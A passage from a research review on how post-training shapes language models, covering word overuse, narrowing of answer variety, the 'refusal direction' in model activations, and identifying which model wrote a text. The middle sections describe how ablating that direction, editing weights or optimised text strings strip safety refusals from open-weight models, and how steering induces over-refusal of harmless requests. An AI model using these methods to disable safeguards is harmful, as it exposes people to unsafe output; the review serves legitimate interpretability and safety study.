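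Juzek and Ward tried again a year later. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they had the base and finished versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. "Nuanced" was about 84 times as frequent in the finished model's text as in the base model's. The ratio is so large because the base model hardly used the word, perhaps once or twice in 2.3 million words. But "underscore" also rose, from 4 uses per million words to 125.

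The researchers then generated pairs of abstracts with the same content and similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They left out "delve" and other well-known examples. After they excluded careless raters, 4,039 judgements remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

That is a slight preference, but preference training can magnify it. The training objective given earlier, which rewards a high score r and penalises distance from the starting model, has a known best solution:

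π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Researchers usually assume that the difference between two replies' scores equals the log of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here that is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. With β = 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of the preferred text by exp(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6. Two versions that began equally likely would end up at 72% and 28%. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and a factor of 2.6 for a whole abstract doesn't explain an 84-fold rise in one word's frequency. But the calculation shows how a preference that raters would barely notice in themselves can become a visible habit in the model.

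Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the two Llama versions also differ in instruction tuning and safety measures. They consider human feedback the most plausible cause because nothing links the other differences to overused words. Their raters' choices support that view. The study offers no evidence that safety examples caused the overuse, and a model rarely has anything to refuse when continuing a medical abstract. Whatever their cause, habits like these can help detect machine-written text and identify its source.

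### The case that post-training narrows answers

The cause of the narrowing in what models say is more disputed than the cause of the narrowing in how they say it. In the comparison of Qwen3-14B with its base model described earlier, Liu grouped answers that shared at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent letters. Across 200 questions with ten answers each, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and Qwen3-14B averaged 3.58.

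This damages a popular way of detecting when a model is unsure, which is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. If n_k of ten answers fall into group k, the disagreement is

H = −Σ_k (n_k/10) log(n_k/10)

Ten different answers give H = 2.30, and ten matching ones give H = 0. A model that has settled on one answer therefore gets H = 0 whether that answer is right or wrong. In a larger test of 790 questions, the answers to 40% of the questions fell into a single group, and on those questions the method's AUROC for spotting errors was 0.500, no better than chance.

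The probabilities of individual tokens did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.603, because the model can spread probability over several next words even when they all lead to the same answer. Increasing the randomness of sampling helped only a little. In a smaller test, the share of questions with a single group fell from 62% at a low setting to 38% at a high one.

Agreement isn't always a fault. All ten answers to a question about swallowing watermelon seeds correctly stated that the seeds pass through harmlessly. The measure also depends on answer length, because longer answers share a smaller proportion of their letter pairs. In Liu's test of 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 200 reduced the share of single-group questions from 32% to 8%. However, Liu also reports a share of 33.5% at 200 tokens in a run of 200 questions.

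The effect was also much smaller in other models. Only 5.5% of questions produced a single group with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 1.0% with Mistral-7B, compared with 28.5% for Qwen. Liu then followed two other models through their training stages. These are the average numbers of groups among ten answers:

| Finished model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
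| Zephyr (7B) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu blames preference training, because the share of questions for which Zephyr's answers all fell into one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups just as much as preference training did. In Tülu 3, the loss was small, and the later stages restored most of it. Post-training evidently can narrow a model's answers, but the effect of each stage varies.

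### Preferences already in the base model

Fortier and colleagues agree that finished models are repetitive but trace the repetition to pre-training. They put 100 open-ended requests to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training, collected 50 answers to each request, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. For most requests, the answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training and reinforcement learning added little. The requests with the most uniform answers at one stage nearly always had the most uniform answers at the next.

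Liu found hardly any narrowing in Tülu 3, but that result and the one from Fortier and colleagues can both be true. Liu compared the letters in answers to factual questions, while Fortier and colleagues compared the meaning of answers to open-ended ones. A model that keeps rewording one idea looks varied by the first method and repetitive by the second.

The preference starts early, but fine-tuning could either create it or bring out one the model already had. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues ran several versions of the metaphor experiment mentioned earlier, all on the Llama 3.1 base model. In the first, they added 30 metaphors to 950 general examples. The metaphors showed the model what form its answers should take, but none covered the five topics used in the test. The model still came to favour certain metaphors, such as the river for time.

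In new training runs with one added metaphor per topic, the metaphor's image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers when it was already the model's most common image for that topic, and in 1% to 12% when it was only the sixth most common. Implausible images involving food, including the sandwich, did not take hold at all.

The researchers conclude from this that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. But in their follow-up, the model did learn the implausible time metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data, and even seven copies made up less than 1% of that small dataset. The experiment therefore better supports a weaker claim, that a model needs more examples to learn a new habit than to strengthen an existing one. It also covers only one base model, five topics and a far smaller dataset than any commercial developer would use.

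The strongest support comes from base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Asked to complete a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 produced images from rubber bands to worms. When the prompt began with a cheerful offer to help, or with three well-known metaphors, it produced rivers and thieves instead. Convergence therefore doesn't require post-training. But the answers depend heavily on the prompt, and examples with a nature theme shifted them towards mist, seeds and fog. The pre-training data of some current base models also includes instructions, so these models may have learned part of the assistant's manner from it.

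Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, offer a way to connect the two accounts. They asked Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 to make fifteen random choices, such as picking a digit, with 100 lead-ins for each. The base models' preferences changed with the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, the lead-in hardly mattered, and each model chose in roughly the proportions its base model had shown with one particular lead-in. Preference training and reinforcement learning then concentrated the choices further.

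On this account, the base model has many sets of preferences and fine-tuning locks in one of them. However, the researchers picked the best match out of 100 candidates after the fact, which makes a fairly close match easier to find. The pattern also weakened for numbers from 1 to 500, and the researchers could not find the original set of preferences for open-ended tasks.

### What the training stages show

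Karouzos and colleagues found that the choice of training data affects how much a model's answers vary in meaning, which suggests that post-training does more than reveal a fixed set of preferences. They followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks and measured how far apart sixteen answers were in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's figure.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
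|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different points. Think learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, while Instruct's fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. Instruct also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its fine-tuning raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. RL-Zero skipped imitation and preference training and kept nearly all of its variety. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore the lost variety.

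The versions differ in more than the breadth of their data, and Karouzos and colleagues claim only that the losses correlate with that breadth. Some of the lost variety was also wrong answers. When they compared only correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, even though the finished models' stories were much more alike.

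Skobelev and colleagues add that fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's answers. They divided a model's collision probability by that of people answering the same question, so a ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do. Before further fine-tuning, three of the four small instruction-tuned models they tested had ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on opinion surveys. On programming tasks, where the researchers compared the structure of the programs, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and the model with the lowest ratio was more varied than human programmers. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

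They also prove that

|C_model − C_people| ≤ √KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If KL is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates varied data closely enough must itself be varied, and by the same reasoning a close imitation of two teachers will be about as narrow as the teachers are. This says nothing about preference training, which favours the best-scoring answers instead of copying a population.

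Fortier and colleagues therefore have the better explanation of which answers a model gives most often, since these were usually its most common answers before post-training. They are less convincing on how much the range of answers narrows. Olmo 3 kept between 34% and 93% of its variety depending on how its developers trained it from the same base model, so post-training is itself a cause of narrowing.

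### How much safety data contributes

Safety data clearly does make refusals less varied. In the experiments described above, Kim and Kim made a model's opening words far more predictable by adding one stock sentence to its safety examples. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between varied requests and nearly identical replies. The metaphor experiment suggests why such repetition works even if a base model has no tendency to refuse. A handful of repeats was enough to teach a model an unnatural metaphor, while safety prompts made up 4% of Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data. The comparison is loose, because the metaphor experiment repeated one exact question and answer, while refusals follow many different requests.

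No study here shows what percentage of the narrowing in ordinary answers comes from safety data. Safety data can't be necessary for narrowing, since the Llama base model compared time to a river 87% of the time without any post-training. It is also an unlikely cause of the narrowing in mathematics, where sixteen answers from a finished Olmo model amounted to only about 1.3 distinct ones. It is a more plausible cause on contested subjects, because a model trained to be cautious might well give everyone the same careful answer. On questions about people's values, Think lost 78% of its variety, one of its steepest losses. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that loss to the two teachers, but they did not vary the safety data.

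Researchers could train Olmo 3 with and without safety examples, as proposed earlier. For a clean comparison, they would replace each safety example in the second version, in both fine-tuning and preference training, with an ordinary example of similar length from the same teacher. They would also need to remove any refusals from that version's chat data. A third version would keep the harmful requests but vary the wording of the refusals, which would separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of the template. Each version would need several training runs, because a single run can't show how much results vary by chance.

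The researchers would then measure how varied the answers are to neutral questions, contested questions and harmless questions that sound dangerous, holding answer length fixed and scoring correct answers separately. They could also count hedges in the same answers. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures both variety and resistance to harmful requests, but it compares training objectives, not datasets with and without safety examples.

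In the notation used earlier for the attribution problem, with B, N and F now standing for each model's variety, the share due to safety data is

(N − F) / (B − F)

If the base model gave nine distinct answers out of ten, the version trained without safety data gave five, and the full version gave four, safety data would account for one-fifth of the lost variety. That figure would apply only to Olmo's recipe. Zephyr and Tülu 3 went through similar stages, but one lost variety during preference training while the other gained it.

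## The refusal direction inside the model

When a prompt is harmful, a model's activations line up with a particular direction, which researchers call the refusal direction. They can change the activations along it while the model runs and see how this affects its refusals. This gives better evidence of what causes refusals than counting phrases does.

### Finding a direction and changing it

The usual method is difference in means. Researchers run a model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, and record the activations at one layer and one position in the text. They average each group and subtract:

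r = (mean for refused requests) − (mean for answered requests)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, an arrow of length 1 that keeps only the direction. Steering adds some amount α of it to the activations x:

x′ = x + α r̂

A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one pushes it away. Directional ablation instead removes whatever part of x lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

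The dot product r̂ · x multiplies the matching entries of r̂ and x and adds the results.

In an invented example where activations have only two entries, the mean is (4, 5) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (5, 5) has 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along r̂. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Adding five units of r̂ to (1, 1) gives (4, 5), which moves the mean for answered requests to the mean for refused ones.

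### The original experiments

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer for every template token after the user's instruction, and each combination of layer and token gave one candidate direction. They then used 64 other instructions to pick the candidate that best controlled refusals while changing little else.

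They sorted the instructions by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused them. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so both methods give similar groups, which leaves open whether the direction represents refusal or harm.

Removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions and produced unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

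The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation. They tested some of the edited models on 159 harmful requests, and the table shows how often those models complied.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
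| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model reads before the user's message. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found that its content alone did not seem to explain the gap.

The edit had little effect on the models' performance on other tasks. On tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, scores stayed within the margin of error for all but two models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where a model's caution may help it answer correctly.

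### What "mediated by" means

The claim that a direction mediates refusal means that a harmful request changes the model's activations along that direction, and that this change causes the model to refuse. If so, removing the direction should stop refusals and adding it should cause them. Arditi and colleagues found both, and describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The Llama 2 results weaken the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. With its default system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model still resisted more than 95% of the harmful requests after the researchers removed the direction, so something else in the model could evidently keep it refusing.

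The evidence that the direction is sufficient has a different weakness. A strong push can move the activations to values that no ordinary request produces, and the model may then refuse for reasons unrelated to its normal refusals. Ablation can also produce unusual values. In the invented example, it sets the value along r̂ to zero, while the average answered request has 1.4 units. Researchers can check whether pushes of the same size in random directions have the same effect, as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) did. Such a check shows that the chosen direction matters, but not that the model normally uses it in the same way.

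Even if the causal claim is right, the mechanism behind refusal may be complex. Unplugging a computer stops every program, but the power cable does none of the computing. The model has to process the language of a request and identify what the user wants before the request can affect the refusal direction, and identifying the direction doesn't explain how the model does this. Difference in means also produces exactly one direction for each layer and position, however many processes contributed to it. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and said that the meaning of the direction was unclear.

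### One direction or many

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions differently, starting from a random direction and adjusting it step by step. They continued until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

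Removing the resulting directions lowered TruthfulQA scores less than removing those from difference in means. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unmodified, 52.8 without the difference-in-means direction and 56.7 without the optimised one. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction, so some of the drop in the original experiments probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

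The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They found cones, which are sets of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero

The directions b are at right angles to each other, and in principle any combination of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

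This result is compatible with the original experiments, because removing one direction can be enough even if removing a different one would also work. But it means that no single direction is *the* refusal direction.

Directions in a cone can affect one another, so they do not each represent a separate mechanism. If two directions are at right angles, removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new activations from what is left. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often weakened another in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other this way at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

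This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part. But the researchers trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline harmless requests, such as incomplete questions, requests to process images they can't process, and questions that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

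In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity near zero, so these directions were related but far from identical. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

The researchers then steered each model on 200 prompts, of which half deserved a refusal and half were harmless. The unmodified model refused 50% of each group. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate on prompts that deserved a refusal, followed by the rate on harmless prompts.

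| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.98 |
| Requests for professional advice | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
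| Incomplete requests | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.47 |

Steering along almost any of the directions increased refusal and over-refusal together, but the choice of direction affected how the model refused. Steering along the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and steering along the one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

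At these strengths, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which makes any two directions look alike. Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off at weaker strengths, which is more convincing. The direction from incomplete requests was an exception, since it left Qwen's overall refusal rates almost unchanged.

Ablating the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the non-safety categories. On a pooled set of prompts that the models had refused, ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model, compared with only 2% to 14% for the safety direction. The latter range is surprisingly low if ablating the safety direction suppresses safety refusals, unless the pool contained few of them.

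A small example shows why steering along different directions can have the same effect even when ablating them does not. Suppose two directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first number is a part they share. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding either one raises the shared part by the same amount. But if a request produces activations of (1, 0, 1), ablating (1, 1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which keeps half of the shared part and all of the part specific to that kind of refusal.

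Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, while other features were specific to particular subjects or styles. The researchers present their interventions as evidence that the directions are relevant to refusal, but do not claim to prove that the directions causally mediate it.

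### Recognising harm and refusing

The original direction came from comparing harmful and harmless instructions, so it could represent either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish the two by examining activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template has added its markers.

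The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. When the model answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for other answered requests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that the later activations also represent harmfulness and the model has misjudged the request by then.

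Zhao and colleagues therefore extracted a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, although the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. To tell their effects apart, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

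The test clearly shows that the directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because pushing the model towards refusing could also make it answer "No". *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) supports the more cautious conclusion that harmfulness and refusal have "partially distinct" representations.

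Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong, so a developer can check the harmfulness signal to catch harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse. On harmful prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, a detector built on this idea was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Developers can also train a model to link the two signals more closely, as in *HARC* (2026).

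Recognising harm may involve only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of Olmo 3's activations between matched pairs of requests to see which parts affected refusals and which affected moral judgements. Refusal depended on a narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the model's general moral representations. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely affected the model's moral judgements.

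This causal test used only 42 pairs of requests and one model. In a less thorough comparison of several models, Llama's refusals drew on broad moral content, so the narrow signal in Olmo does not hold for all models.

### How much comes from safety training

Post-training evidently does much to create the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction in the same way for Olmo 3's base model and its finished version, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155, about twice what a matched comparison with unrelated directions would give. The similarity hardly changed over 13 late pre-training checkpoints, so the base model was not gradually developing the finished direction. Directions for moral content changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757 between the base and fine-tuned models.

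*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from the Llama 3.1 base model generally failed to control refusals in the post-trained versions. But earlier work discussed in the paper had found that base models refuse some harmful requests, and that a post-trained model's direction could steer its base model. The base model may already be able to respond to the direction without making much use of it.

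These comparisons have the attribution problem described earlier, because they include all of post-training. The refusal direction depends on the training method as well as the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that three training objectives produced refusal directions that differed from one another and from the base model's.

The most specific evidence about refusal examples comes from *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), which calculated how training on the first token of refusals would change the activations of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The calculated changes partly matched the model's refusal direction.

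Labunets connects this to the stock openings described earlier. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, every example pushes the activations in a similar direction. He measures the variety of first tokens by their stable rank, which for this purpose equals

1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The measure of how varied the refusal openings are is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. More varied openings tended to spread the changes over more directions, which made refusals harder to remove. The stock phrase may therefore help explain why a single direction has so much influence, at least in this small model.

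### Other languages

The refusal direction found with English prompts also works in other languages, which suggests that it represents more than English phrases such as "I'm sorry". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages. In every language where the models normally refused harmful requests, removing the English direction greatly increased the share they answered. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90%.

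The models often failed to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba even without intervention. Gemma 2 9B answered 57% of them before Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction and 87% afterward.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have less training data than most of the original languages. The table shows how often the model answered harmful requests.

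| Language | No intervention | English direction added | Language's own direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | at least 90% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 72% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 92% |

The Belarusian direction worked much like the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect, even in their own languages. When the model rarely refuses in a language, it treats harmful and harmless requests mostly the same way, so a direction from that language may have little to do with refusal. But adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir and Tajik by more than half, so the model could refuse in those languages, although it rarely did.

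Ivanova adjusted for the fact that a model that already answers 92% of harmful requests has little room to answer more. For a rate c_before without the intervention and c_after with it, the measure is

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

A Δ of 1 means the intervention removed every remaining refusal, and a Δ of 0 means it changed nothing. Removing the Tajik direction in Tajik gave a Δ of 0, so the 92% compliance rate is not evidence of a successful transfer.

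A model can detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. Simple classifiers could usually separate harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations, even in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, where the models refused much less reliably than in English. However, the harm signal was often too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers, so the harm signal itself may be lost in those languages.

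### Multiple choice and written reasoning

Refusals also depend on the answer format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open-ended form. On those questions, their multiple-choice answers were correct about as often as on the rest.

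In Llama, the activations for open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen showed the same pattern, but it was too weak and noisy to confirm the finding.

The instruction to answer with a letter seems to suppress the refusal. Llama's choice of letter formed quickly in its middle layers, whereas the signal to refuse an open-ended question built up gradually. The researchers then disabled ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) chosen because they favoured the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads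 in the same layers had little effect.

The experiment supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the chance of starting a refusal is still only 5%, so these heads explain only part of the effect. In any case, a model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge poorly predicts whether it would refuse an ordinary question on the same subject.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that writing out reasoning before answering disrupts simple steering in a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could switch the model from refusing to complying, or the reverse. In models that reason this way, the activations at the end of the prompt may not determine whether the model will refuse.

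### Who can use the direction

Steering and ablation need white-box access, so customers of a closed service can't use either method. Developers can use them to study their own models' refusals, and some people remove refusals from open-weight models and publish the modified models.

However, text does affect activations. Arditi and colleagues studied one optimised string that made the small Qwen 1.8B model answer harmful requests. Adding the string to a harmful request weakened the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. The string also shifted the attention of several important heads from the harmful instruction to itself. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised text to suppress one of their independent directions, and this text got harmful answers 36% of the time.

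In both cases, the researchers worked with open-weight models, and text attacks do not transfer reliably to other models.

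## Identifying which model produced an output

An attacker targeting a particular model needs to know which services run it. Customers may want to check that they are getting the model they pay for, and fraud investigators may want to know which model a scam uses. Refusals can help identify the model in each case, but so can most other text it writes.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and names

A fingerprint is a measurable pattern that identifies a model or the family it descends from. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from characteristics the model already has, such as its weights or typical behavior, from watermarks, which a developer usually inserts on purpose. A customer who doubts a vendor's claims can look for a fingerprint without help, but can't add a watermark to a model that somebody else runs.

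Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested 42 model versions, and only one correctly identified its exact version. Two versions of OpenChat answered that they were ChatGPT, which usually indicates training on another model's outputs. A company can also instruct its chatbot to give a false name. In *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025), using one model to repeatedly question another about its identity produced the right answer only 31.6% of the time.

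A false name can still work as a fingerprint if the model gives it consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, while the medium-sized Phi-3 models correctly call themselves Phi.

The available methods depend on the investigator's access. Passive identification uses text a model wrote in response to other people's prompts. In active probing, the investigator chooses the prompts. A white-box ancestry test compares the weights or activations of a suspect model with those of its possible ancestor. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual purpose as finding out whether someone copied or modified a model without permission.

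### How much one refusal reveals

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular model wrote a reply:

P(model | reply) = P(reply | model) · P(model) / P(reply)

P(model) is the probability before seeing the reply, and P(reply) is the overall chance of such a reply across all the candidate models.

Suppose a service runs one of three equally likely models, which open their refusals with "I'm sorry" at different rates. The numbers here are invented.

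| Model | Rate of "I'm sorry" | Probability after one such reply | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 82% | 98% |
| B | 0.10 | 12% | 2% |
| C | 0.05 | 6% | 0.5% |

After one reply, the probability for model A is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 82%. The calculation for two replies uses the square of each rate. An apology is evidence only because the rates differ, so if all three models apologised 70% of the time, it would not help identify the model.

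The last column assumes that the second reply is independent of the first. This would be false if each model always opened its reply to a given request the same way, with model A apologising in response to 70% of harmful requests and B and C doing so at their own rates. Sending the same request again would then produce the same opening whichever model was running, so the probability for A would stay at 82%, but a different request would give new evidence.

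Some real models come close to this. Most of GPT-4o's refusals that included no reason were identical, and Li and colleagues say the rest differed mainly by small changes in punctuation. Even different requests may not give fully independent evidence, since a system prompt with an instruction to be polite could add an apology to every refusal.

The calculation also assumes that one of the three models wrote the reply. A separate filter may instead have blocked the request, although *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports that outsiders can usually tell a filter's block from a model's own refusal.

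### Recognising models by their ordinary answers

Passive identification works well without refusals. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts came from a collection of general conversations and instructions. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

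The first token alone was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. For example, GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the text in the prompt. Stock openings therefore identify models in ordinary answers as well as in refusals.

Sun and colleagues ran the same test on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and on their base models. They also altered the answers and retrained the classifier after each change to find out which features it needed.

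| What the classifier saw | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Layout only (headings, lists, bold text) | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Answers summarised by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
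| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Word choice provides most of the information about which model wrote a text, since shuffling the words had only a limited effect on identification accuracy. Paraphrasing did not hide the source, which suggests that models also differ in the content of their outputs. Layout was a strong clue for finished models but a weak one for base models, which mostly write plain text.

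The gap between 96.3% and 87.3% could come from post-training or from the difference in prompts, since the instruction-tuned models answered chat prompts and the base models continued passages from web pages. Most of the gap seems to come from one pair, Llama and Qwen. The classifier could tell their instruction-tuned versions apart 97.8% of the time but their base versions only 81.7% of the time. For each of the other five pairs, the two figures were less than two percentage points apart.

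Safety training can add to a model's fingerprint, but models without it were also easy to recognise. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could distinguish models trained on the same data, even when they differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Differences in data also leave traces. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), a classifier trained to tell pre-training datasets apart could also identify which dataset a model had learned from.

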